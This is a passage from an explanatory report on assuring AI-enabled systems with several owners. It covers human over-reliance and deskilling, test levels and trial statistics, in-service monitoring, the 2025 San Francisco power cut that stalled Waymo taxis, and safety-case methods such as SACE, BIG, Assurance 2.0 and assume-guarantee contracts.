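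Information about an AI's limits lets people adjust their reliance before an error occurs, for example when a call handler's screen shows that the AI cannot analyse the call. But the supplier must first know those limits, and an AI may not detect when it is operating outside them.

People also need time to use the information. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that advises air traffic controllers where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing sequence. If the display makes its advice slow to understand, some controllers may learn to ignore it and others may accept it without understanding it, so the same flaw can cause both too little reliance and too much.

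Explaining an AI's output can encourage people to accept it even when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the people themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint results of the people and the AI. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites a study in which people lost less trust in a robot that behaved unexpectedly if it explained its decisions. Keeping that trust is useful if the behaviour was safe, but harmful if it was the first sign of a fault.

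Explanations are more likely to help when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) supports this with results from mazes of varying difficulty. A call handler can quickly check an alert that shows the caller's words "he's gone blue". A fluent paragraph explaining why the AI suspects a cardiac arrest would take longer to read and might be convincing even when the AI had misheard. An assurer should therefore test explanations on wrong outputs as well as right ones, and measure whether people override more of the wrong ones.

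### Trust and skill change over time

People may trust an aid more just because they have grown used to it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), trust in an AI teammate rose significantly over three sessions in 12 teams. A person played the AI, which is a common research method. The researchers welcome the growing trust as a way to overcome initial bias, but the increase is an improvement only if people trusted the teammate too little at first.

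Long use of an aid may also make people worse at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, and afterwards used it for only some examinations.

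The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The six-point difference is statistically significant, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

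The study does not prove that AI caused the decline in detection. It used existing records, and the patients or working conditions may have differed between the two periods. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. Since such tools usually increase detection, this suggests that something besides a loss of skill had changed.

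The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts. That would call for a remedy other than retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

The possibility still matters to a safety case. Many cases include the claim that staff will take over if the AI fails, but the supporting evidence often predates the AI. If several aids share one network, staff may lose them all at once, so the relevant evidence is how well current staff work without any of them.

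### Evidence of reliance for a safety case

The University of Maryland's research laboratory for intelligence and security, in ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, recommends testing the operator and the machine as one system, in conditions that match its intended use. The report followed a 2021 workshop on testing military AI. It asks whether operators fail to use what is available or rely on it inappropriately. For an arrangement with several aids, the evidence should include:

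- the share of correct outputs that people follow and of wrong outputs that they override, for each aid
- how often people notice a problem when an aid is silent but should have given a warning
- the same measures for the good aids while another aid is faulty
- how well people perform without the aids, measured again at intervals after their introduction
- the training and experience of the people tested, including whether they had seen each aid fail.

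The last item determines who the results apply to. If the operators in a trial spent two days practising with faulty aids, their results are poor evidence about agency staff whose only training is a leaflet.

Wrong outputs from a good AI are rare, which makes it hard to measure how often people override them. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a trial of 500 cases will include about ten errors. If operators override eight of them, the true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Testers can plant more errors, as in the breast-imaging experiment with trainees, but the safety case should then include the aid's error rate in the trial, because frequent errors may make people more careful.

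Once the aids are in use, an organisation can record how often people override each one, and Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. A falling override rate may mean that the aid has improved or that people have stopped checking it. To find out which, someone has to review a sample of accepted outputs as well as the overrides. Managers should not set a target for the override rate, since Team A and Team B would both meet a target of 10%.

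## Testing the whole and watching it in service

An organisation can test an AI-enabled system at several levels, from the model alone to full operation with its ordinary staff. At each new level, testers add something missing from the earlier ones, such as a real network, a tired operator or a neighbouring organisation. The table shows this for the AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

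| Level | What the testers do | What they can newly find |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the AI on recorded calls with known outcomes | Which arrests it misses, and how many false alerts it raises |
| Integrated product | Connect it to the service's telephones, servers and screens | Lost sound, late alerts, too little computing power |
| People in simulation | Have handlers take staged calls, some with wrong alerts or a broken connection | Whether handlers obey, ignore or wait for alerts, and how they cope when several things go wrong together |
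| Limited live use | Use it for real calls in one centre or on some shifts | How real callers respond, and how many extra false alarms the crews have to answer |
| Full operation | Use it everywhere, all year | Rare events, effects of scale, and slow changes in habits and skill |

Testers can find faults such as the undersized servers in the Copenhagen trial by load-testing the integrated product before any patient depends on it. Before live use, a service can also run the AI in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real calls but handlers do not see its alerts. This adds no risk for patients, but testers learn nothing about how handlers react to the alerts.

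The US Department of Defense's guidance on testing AI separates similar levels: the model, the system that contains it, the people who use that system, and realistic operation. In March 2026 the department's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, also called for comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Testers who have all three results are more likely to find out why a joint result is poor.

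Later levels are more realistic, but they do not replace the earlier ones. A team can give a model a thousand difficult calls in an afternoon, whereas a live trial might produce a few dozen in a year. Simulation also allows tests that would be irresponsible to run on the public, such as cutting the power to a city.

Limited live use is particularly poor at revealing problems of scale. Suppose a firm tries out 20 driverless taxis with 20 remote assistants, who answer when a vehicle is unsure what to do. Even if all 20 taxis need help at once, none has to wait. If the firm later runs 800 taxis with 40 assistants, the trial provides no evidence about waiting times. The firm would have to simulate the larger fleet, with real assistants answering the requests.

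### How many trials it takes

Suppose testers want to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers then look for the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The bound falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 30,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 47,000 trials for the same bound, and with two failures they need about 63,000.

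Even a good system will often fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the system has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The testers should decide beforehand what they will do after a failure. If they repair the fault and keep counting, the total will include successes from a different version of the system.

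An ambulance service may take 30,000 calls in a few weeks. But if about 1% of calls are cardiac arrests, a service that takes half a million calls a year handles about 5,000 arrests a year. Testing a claim about arrests alone on 30,000 cases would then take six years of live use.

Testers can sometimes show that a failure rate is low with fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If a system fails only in fog, and fog is present in 1% of uses, a failure rate below 1 in 100 in fog keeps the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. About 300 successful trials in fog would support this. The argument also depends on fog being the only danger and being present in no more than 1% of uses.

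Independence is often the hardest condition to meet in a system of systems. A thousand driverless taxis crossing junctions during one power cut share the same software, remote staff and failed traffic lights, so they provide one trial of how the fleet copes with power cuts, not a thousand. A company that had come through ten power cuts without trouble could say with 95% confidence only that it would have trouble in no more than 26% of future ones, provided they were like the first ten. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.)

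### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply to one version of the system, used in a particular way. A new model changes the system, and so may a new headset, a different rota or a rule that handlers must explain every override. Growth can change it too. If a service doubles its vehicles but not its remote staff, the old evidence about delays no longer applies, even if every part is identical.

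In a system of systems these changes arrive often, because no one sets a common schedule. If six owners each update their constituent every three months, the whole changes about every 15 days. At 1,000 uses a day, each version would get about 15,000 uses, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 5,000 at best. No version would be in use long enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 from its own record.

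The owners can keep some of their earlier test results after each change. Suppose a supplier replays 30,000 recorded calls through the old and new versions of its AI, and the output differs in 300. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the share of outputs that changed. Here that share is 1%, a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the old result alone cannot show that the new version meets the limit. But people need to review only the 300 changed outputs. If they find no failures among them, and the old version had none in the same calls, the supplier has 30,000 successful trials of the new version.

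This result covers only the model. The service would still need to repeat some tests with people, because handlers may ask different questions once the alerts change. It could usually keep its evidence about things the update cannot affect, such as ambulance journey times. It must be cautious in deciding what those are, because retraining a learned model to understand one accent may change how it handles another. Introducing the update in one centre first limits the harm if someone has misjudged which evidence still applies.

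The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal with no legal effect until the commission votes for it, would require a driverless taxi operator to update its passenger safety plan when it adds a new type of vehicle. An operator that extends its service to a new area would not need to attest again to its experience on the road, because it already has that experience. This is sensible for basic driving skill, but experience in one city is weaker evidence about how a fleet will cope with another city's fire service, or about how many vehicles a remote team can support.

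### Monitoring in service

No test covers everything, so the owners have to keep checking whether their evidence still applies. They can start with the warning signs in the analyst's record of assumptions, and should check each one often enough to leave time to act on the result.

Failures are often too rare to give early warning. Suppose a service handles 1,000 uses a day and normally has three failures a month, and the failure rate then doubles. Six failures in the next month would not prove that the rate had changed, because the old rate would produce six or more by chance in about one month in twelve. Behaviour that occurs more often can show a change sooner. If operators normally override 10% of an AI's outputs, there should usually be between about 80 and 120 overrides in 1,000 outputs. A drop to 60 would probably mean that something had changed.

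Leading indicators are measurements that tend to change before harm occurs. The triggers in the table are illustrative, since each owner would have to choose figures from its own hazard analysis.

| Indicator | What a change may mean | Possible trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The AI, or people's reliance on it, has changed | Outside its normal range: review a sample of outputs |
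| Longest wait for a human answer | Demand has outgrown the staff | Over two minutes: take some machines out of service |
| Time for which an aid is unavailable | A shared network or supplier is failing | Over an hour in a week: test whether staff can work without it |
| Complaints from neighbouring organisations | Harm is occurring where the owner has no sensors | The same complaint after a repair: repeat the hazard analysis |

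Average figures can hide a growing queue. Suppose a fleet of vehicles sends 15 requests a minute to 20 remote assistants, who can each answer one a minute. Most vehicles get an answer almost at once. If requests rise to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 vehicles are waiting. A vehicle that joins the queue then waits seven and a half minutes. The assistants still take one minute over each request, so a manager who tracked only their speed would miss the delay.

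Owners also need to tell each other about changes before making them, whether they are adding machines or installing new software. In a useful notice, the owner explains what will change and when, which stated behaviour the change may affect, how they tested it and how to reverse it. An urgent security repair may leave no time for advance notice, but the owner can still tell the others immediately afterwards, and they can watch their indicators more closely.

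An owner might respond to a trigger by slowing its machines, keeping them out of one area or returning to an earlier version, rather than withdrawing a constituent completely. Withdrawal can be dangerous if a hospital no longer has the staff to work without the AI, or if hundreds of vehicles stop where they are. The owners should therefore test how they would withdraw a constituent, and agree on who must act when an alarm sounds.

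### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first detailed account, explains that a vehicle sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it began service and had found them effective in smaller power cuts.

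Three records make it possible to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission in January, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) replied in February on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) describes text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

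| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and for some hours Waymo sees no notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic | Transportation Agency |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
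| From 5:14 pm | A disabled Waymo vehicle blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | Transportation Agency |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a vehicle is blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless vehicles | Transportation Agency |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive confirms to the mayor that all vehicles have parked or are returning | Mass Transit |

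#### How large the problem was

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In more than 96% of them, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. But the company gave no figure for a normal Saturday, which would have shown how many stops were unusual.

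The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo vehicles blocking public transport, and one delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. City officials believe many more incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency. They also concede they cannot fully separate the effects of the taxis from those of the power cut. Their filing does not establish whether the delay to the ambulance harmed anyone.

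The two sides also had different counts, and neither had a complete record of what had happened. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its vehicles by hand, while the city's records contained at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled vehicles obstructed emergency vehicles. The city could not check this against detailed data on where and for how long vehicles had stopped, because Waymo treats its regular reports of stoppages as confidential.

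#### How the parts affected one another

The power cut turned a normally harmless check into a shared bottleneck. Any vehicle approaching a dark signal could trigger a request, and hundreds of vehicles depended on the same remote operation. When requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, vehicles waited, some of them at junctions, and added to the congestion.

Some of the taxis also blocked each other. In comments on the outage, Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each vehicle separately, because what one vehicle should do depends on where the others are.

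The city's emergency dispatchers were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call. Each attempt to clear a driverless vehicle from their way takes firefighters away from the emergency. They first try hand signals, then the vehicle's speaker or microphone. If the company cannot move the vehicle remotely, it can release the controls so that the firefighters can move it.

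After Waymo suspended the service, its vehicles still had to park or return to their depots through the same dark junctions, and most of the calls about them had yet to come. The power cut that made the withdrawal necessary had also affected Waymo's facilities, which made it harder to carry out.

#### Which test could have exposed it

Tests of a single vehicle would probably have missed the problem. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and waiting for an answer from remote staff is a sensible precaution when it should arrive within seconds. The vehicles had worked with real remote staff during the smaller power cuts, but had never sent so many requests at once.

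Waymo could have exposed the queue by simulating a full fleet among hundreds of dark signals, sending the resulting requests to its remote assistants, and measuring the longest wait. Even a rough calculation like the one above would have shown how many simultaneous requests the team could handle. Waymo mentions no such test in its answer about the outage.

Exposing the trouble with the hotline would have required an exercise with the city. In a tabletop exercise, staff from each organisation talk through an imagined emergency and say what they would do at each point. If dispatchers had also made real calls to the hotline during the exercise, the waiting times would have been obvious.

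The city's records also contained a warning from six months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. A shared procedure for reviewing complaints from neighbouring organisations might have led the company to test the hotline under load.

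Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there need fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but the update also weakens some of the old evidence. People confirmed some of the earlier crossings, so those crossings do not show how safely the vehicles would cross without confirmation. Waymo needs separate evidence about collisions and near misses at dark junctions, as well as about delays.

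Operators that fix their response to power cuts still have to prepare for other emergencies. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports two proposals. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Backup staff would help with a queue of requests from vehicles, but not if an earthquake also disabled the communication network. Testers should therefore also simulate a network failure in which vehicles cannot reach anyone.

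#### What the regulators did

San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to update them when their fleets or service areas grow. The agencies also wanted operators to test the plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. These requests address effects of scale that the smaller power cuts had not revealed.

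In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, adopted new rules. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), operators must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed, and operators then have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave. Operators must also prepare a structured safety case and report vehicles that become immobile, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size or where it operates. The announcement lists no joint exercises with city services. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

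These rules deal directly with the hotline, but an operator that meets the time limits on a quiet day might still miss them in a crisis. Ordering vehicles to leave an area also does not free one that is stuck. During the December power cut, the city messaged operators at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area around a fire. At 5:43 pm, dispatchers were asking Waymo to remove a vehicle that was fully blocking a nearby street.

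On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic around the city's celebrations stranded more Waymo vehicles, which ran out of power and had to be towed, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Four days later, the US road safety regulator wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes that letter as part of the background to SB 1246, a state law the governor signed on 30 September. The law requires operators to provide technicians who can help at the scene and to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. Local authorities will be able to penalise operators whose vehicles block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. Most of the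 requirements do not apply until July 2028.

Regulatory responsibility remained divided. When Waymo applied to extend its passenger service, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled vehicles could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the application in August. Commission staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, but they ruled the transit agency's objection out of scope because the DMV oversees the safe operation of the vehicles on public roads. The decision followed the commission's rules, but it meant the review did not examine how the taxis and public transport interact.

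On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways until the company provides new evidence that its corrections work. Three Waymo vehicles had entered a closed construction area on a freeway on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo had paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The problem recurred after these measures, and that recurrence triggered the partial withdrawal. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

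A week later Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service after a storm, when several of its taxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had already paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets. A vehicle that stops at deep water may pass a test of its own safety, but testers would also need to know what happens to traffic when many vehicles stop at once.

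## Joining safety arguments from separate owners

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had records of how its vehicles behaved at dark traffic lights, and the city had records of how long its dispatchers waited on hold. Neither set of records could show that a fire engine would get through in another power cut. Somebody has to join evidence from several owners into one safety case to support a claim like that.

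Such a case starts with a top claim about the whole. Under it are claims about each constituent and claims about how the constituents interact, each with its own evidence. For the AI that listens to emergency calls, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: callers who report a cardiac arrest quickly hear how to start chest compressions | The claims below | Ambulance service |
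| The AI flags most arrests in calls it can analyse | Tests on recorded calls | AI supplier |
| Handlers give correct instructions | Training records and call audits | Ambulance service |
| Clear sound reaches the AI, even when many calls arrive at once | Load tests of the connected product | Supplier and service together |
| Handlers act on correct alerts, and go on asking their own questions when there is no alert | Simulations, and audits of calls taken with the AI | Supplier and service together |

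The last two claims are the easiest to leave out, because neither owner's usual tests provide evidence for them. The same gap can occur between departments of one organisation. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a robot that passes two reviews at the US Department of Defense. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a misleading pattern.

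Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. By that definition, an ambulance service can't make its system assured just by collecting good documents from its suppliers.

### SACE and the BIG argument

York's SACE method provides a pattern for arguing that one autonomous system is safe. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) divide the work into eight stages. One of their examples is a robot that delivers packages around an office. The top claim is that the robot is safe enough throughout its operational life. The developers support this with one claim about operation within a defined context and another about operation outside it.

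The developers first define that context in detail. For example, they need to list glass doors separately, because some sensors cannot detect them. They then look for hazardous scenarios, which combine a situation with a decision by the robot. In one such scenario, the robot and a member of staff approach a blind corner from opposite directions, and the robot decides not to slow down. Next, the developers define a "safe operating concept", a set of rules to control these hazards. One rule might be that the robot slows down before every blind corner.

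The developers turn the rules into safety requirements, design the robot to meet them and look for dangers the design introduces. They also plan for the robot leaving its intended context, perhaps because someone has taken it to a warehouse, and they verify the result.

This argument repeats at each level of the design. For every requirement, the developers provide evidence at that level, a claim about the next level down, or both. The rule about corners might lead to one requirement for the brakes and another for the model that detects people. An AMLAS case (York's safety argument for a learned component) can then provide the evidence about the model.

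SACE has limits that matter when there are several owners. It covers only work done before deployment, and Hawkins and colleagues leave out the extra problems of autonomous systems that collaborate. However, they require developers to state how people and the system share responsibility. The office robot, for instance, relies on a person to load packages safely. If another firm employs that person, the robot's developers need evidence from that firm.

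York's BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument connects several arguments of this kind. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with a top-level ethical argument about who benefits from the AI and who bears its risks. One or more SACE arguments support the ethical argument, and arguments about the AI models support the SACE arguments. A model built for one purpose has an AMLAS argument, while the argument for a general-purpose model uses evidence such as capability tests, red teaming and independent audits. Habli and colleagues suggest that an AI navigation service for aviation might need separate system arguments for its ground and airborne equipment.

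They also show how a requirement on the whole system determines the evidence needed for each part. In their example, an AI on a satellite looks for wildfires. The emergency response service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. The AI's developer can test the detection rate, but the three hours also include the wait for the satellite to pass over, the transmission to the ground and the time people take to pass on the alert. Someone has to divide the three hours among the owners of these steps and check that their shares total no more than three hours.

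None of the BIG argument's main parts deals specifically with interactions between separately owned systems, so whoever assembles the case has to add claims about them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases regulate safety effectively. Organisations adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted the danger that a safety case could become mere paperwork.

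### Checking that the claims add up

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is stricter about each step of the argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires the lower claims in each step to prove the higher claim, much as in a mathematical proof, although the evidence is never certain. If the lower claims only suggest the higher one, either the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing.

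A side-claim states what else must be true for a step in an argument to work. Suppose engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. The side-claim is that the list is complete and that they have considered the hazards individually and in combination. At the quarry, where a worker and a central computer could both command a hauler, this side-claim would have required the engineers to examine pairs of commands.

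In the ambulance case, suppose the AI detects most arrests and handlers also recognise most arrests. Concluding that the two together miss very few requires at least two side-claims: that the AI and the handlers do not tend to miss the same calls, and that handlers are as careful with the AI as they were without it. Either may be false. In the lung pathology trial, for example, the pathologists were much more likely to be wrong in cases where the AI was also wrong.

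Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what somebody measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. For example, a supplier might have measured that the AI recognised 84% of the arrests in recordings from Copenhagen, and want to claim that it will recognise most arrests in Wales. The Copenhagen figure doesn't justify that claim by itself, so the supplier needs further evidence about accents and languages.

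#### Recording the doubts

A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that if nobody can reduce a significant remaining doubt, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

For example, a reviewer might write: "Handlers may treat the lack of an alert as evidence that there is no arrest." Simulated calls in which the AI misses an arrest would test this. The Copenhagen trial did not test it, because it included only calls in which the AI had raised an alert.

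Teams can misuse defeaters by recording weak doubts that they can easily dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that they record the reason for each doubt, its assumptions and how seriously it could affect the argument. The reasons matter most when a team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use them to check that decision. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also recommends writing a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. Somebody from another owner's organisation would be a good person to write it, because they have less reason to protect the original argument.

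#### Putting a number on confidence

A conclusion that depends on several claims can be much less certain than each claim alone. Suppose an assurer has 95% confidence in each of five claims. If the claims are independent, confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the assurer doesn't know how the claims are related, it is safer to add the doubts (5 × 5% = 25%), which gives a minimum confidence of 75%. With 20 such claims, the first calculation gives about 36% and the second gives a minimum of 0%.

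Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the results are very low for any long argument and hardly reflect its structure. Their newer method calculates confidence according to why a step has several claims. For example, two different kinds of test for the same fault can increase confidence. They still treat the logic and the search for defeaters as the main checks and use numbers as a supplement.

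Their standard calls for near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they developed it mainly for traditional software, not learned models. Separate owners add another difficulty. The method allows one owner to supply a finished sub-case that appears in the main argument only as its top claim. This helps a supplier keep its technology confidential, but the ambulance service can't search for defeaters in an argument it hasn't seen. The two would need to agree on an independent assessor who could read it.

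### A contract between a supplier and an ambulance service

In an assume-guarantee contract, each party promises certain behaviour as long as stated conditions hold. If a condition fails, the promise that depends on it no longer applies.

| Term | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Audio quality | The service delivers each call to the AI with no more than 1% of the sound missing | The public telephone network is working |
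| Languages | The supplier's AI analyses English and Welsh, and the handler's screen shows when it cannot analyse a call | The audio promise holds |
| Alert time | The AI flags at least 85% of cardiac arrests within 60 seconds of the handler answering | The audio promise holds, and the caller speaks English or Welsh |
| Staffing | Handlers answer every call within 10 seconds, and start compression instructions within 20 seconds of at least 95% of these correct alerts | No handler has more than 12 calls an hour |
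| Update notice | The supplier gives 30 days' notice and reports every result that changes on an agreed set of recorded calls | The service gives the supplier access to the recordings |

The last term is there because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many AI products depend on models that another company can update outside the product owner's control. Without notice of an update, the people running the service would not know when their old evidence had stopped applying.

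The service wants to claim that, when all the conditions hold, at least 80% of people who report an arrest hear compression instructions within 90 seconds. The times are 10, 60 and 20 seconds, which add up to 90. The AI flags 85% of arrests in time and handlers act promptly on 95% of those, so the share is at least 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75%. We can multiply these figures without assuming independence because the 95% refers only to arrests that the AI has already flagged.

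To check the reasoning in general, let A stand for what a party assumes, G for what it guarantees, and E for facts about the environment that neither party controls. The following must hold:

- E and G(service) together imply A(supplier).
- E and G(supplier) together imply A(service).
- E, G(supplier) and G(service) together imply the top claim.

The promises must also not depend on themselves, even indirectly. In this contract, the audio promise depends only on the telephone network, the alert promise depends on the audio promise, and the staffing promise depends only on the number of calls. None of these dependencies is circular, so the conclusion follows if the facts in E are true.

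#### Too many calls

Suppose each handler has 20 calls an hour on a winter evening. Callers wait a minute for an answer, and none hears instructions within 90 seconds. Neither party has broken the contract, because the staffing promise applied only up to 12 calls an hour. If one arrest in ten happens on an evening like this, the share of callers who get prompt instructions falls from about 81% to 73%.

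The logic of the contract is still correct, but one of the facts in E is false when patients most need it to be true. The service could add a weaker promise for busy periods, for example that a neighbouring service takes any call that has waited 20 seconds. It would then have to check that the neighbour is not equally busy on the same evenings.

#### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose the supplier now adds a condition that handlers must keep asking callers about breathing, because the AI analyses the answers. The service agrees, provided the alerts stay reliable, because it expects handlers to lose interest in the questions if the AI keeps interrupting them with false alarms.

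Both promises hold if handlers ask the questions and the alerts are reliable. But if handlers stop asking and the alerts become unreliable, neither party has broken its promise, because each promise applies only if the other party does its part. Both outcomes are consistent with the contract, so no one can tell from it which will happen.

The service could remove the loop by promising to audit and maintain the questions whatever the AI does. The parties could also make each month's promises depend only on the other party's performance in the previous month. If someone has shown that both performed well in the first month, and each promise holds whenever its condition does, then good performance in every later month follows from the month before.

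#### A storm that affects both

The service might also treat the AI and the handlers as backups for each other. Suppose the AI cannot analyse calls in 1% of hours because the sound is poor, and handlers have too many calls in 2% of hours. If these problems were independent, they would coincide in 0.02% of hours, or less than two hours a year.

But a storm can damage telephone lines and cause accidents at the same time. If the sound is poor only during storms that also overload the handlers, both problems occur together in 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. The two owners can find such shared causes only if they compare what their parts depend on. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to look for common causes throughout a system's development, but a supplier that examines only its own AI would not see that the handlers are overloaded.

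Owners can also check the terms during operation. At the Volvo quarry, the SUCCESS project linked safety contracts to the safety case and compared the agreed values with measurements from operation, so that the team could update the contracts and the safety case. The ambulance service could similarly monitor the number of calls per handler.

### Whether anyone can guarantee human behaviour

A good objection to including people in such a contract is that calling a handler's response a guarantee doesn't ensure the handler will respond as specified. The handler may be tired, distracted or frightened, or may have a sound reason to depart from the procedure.

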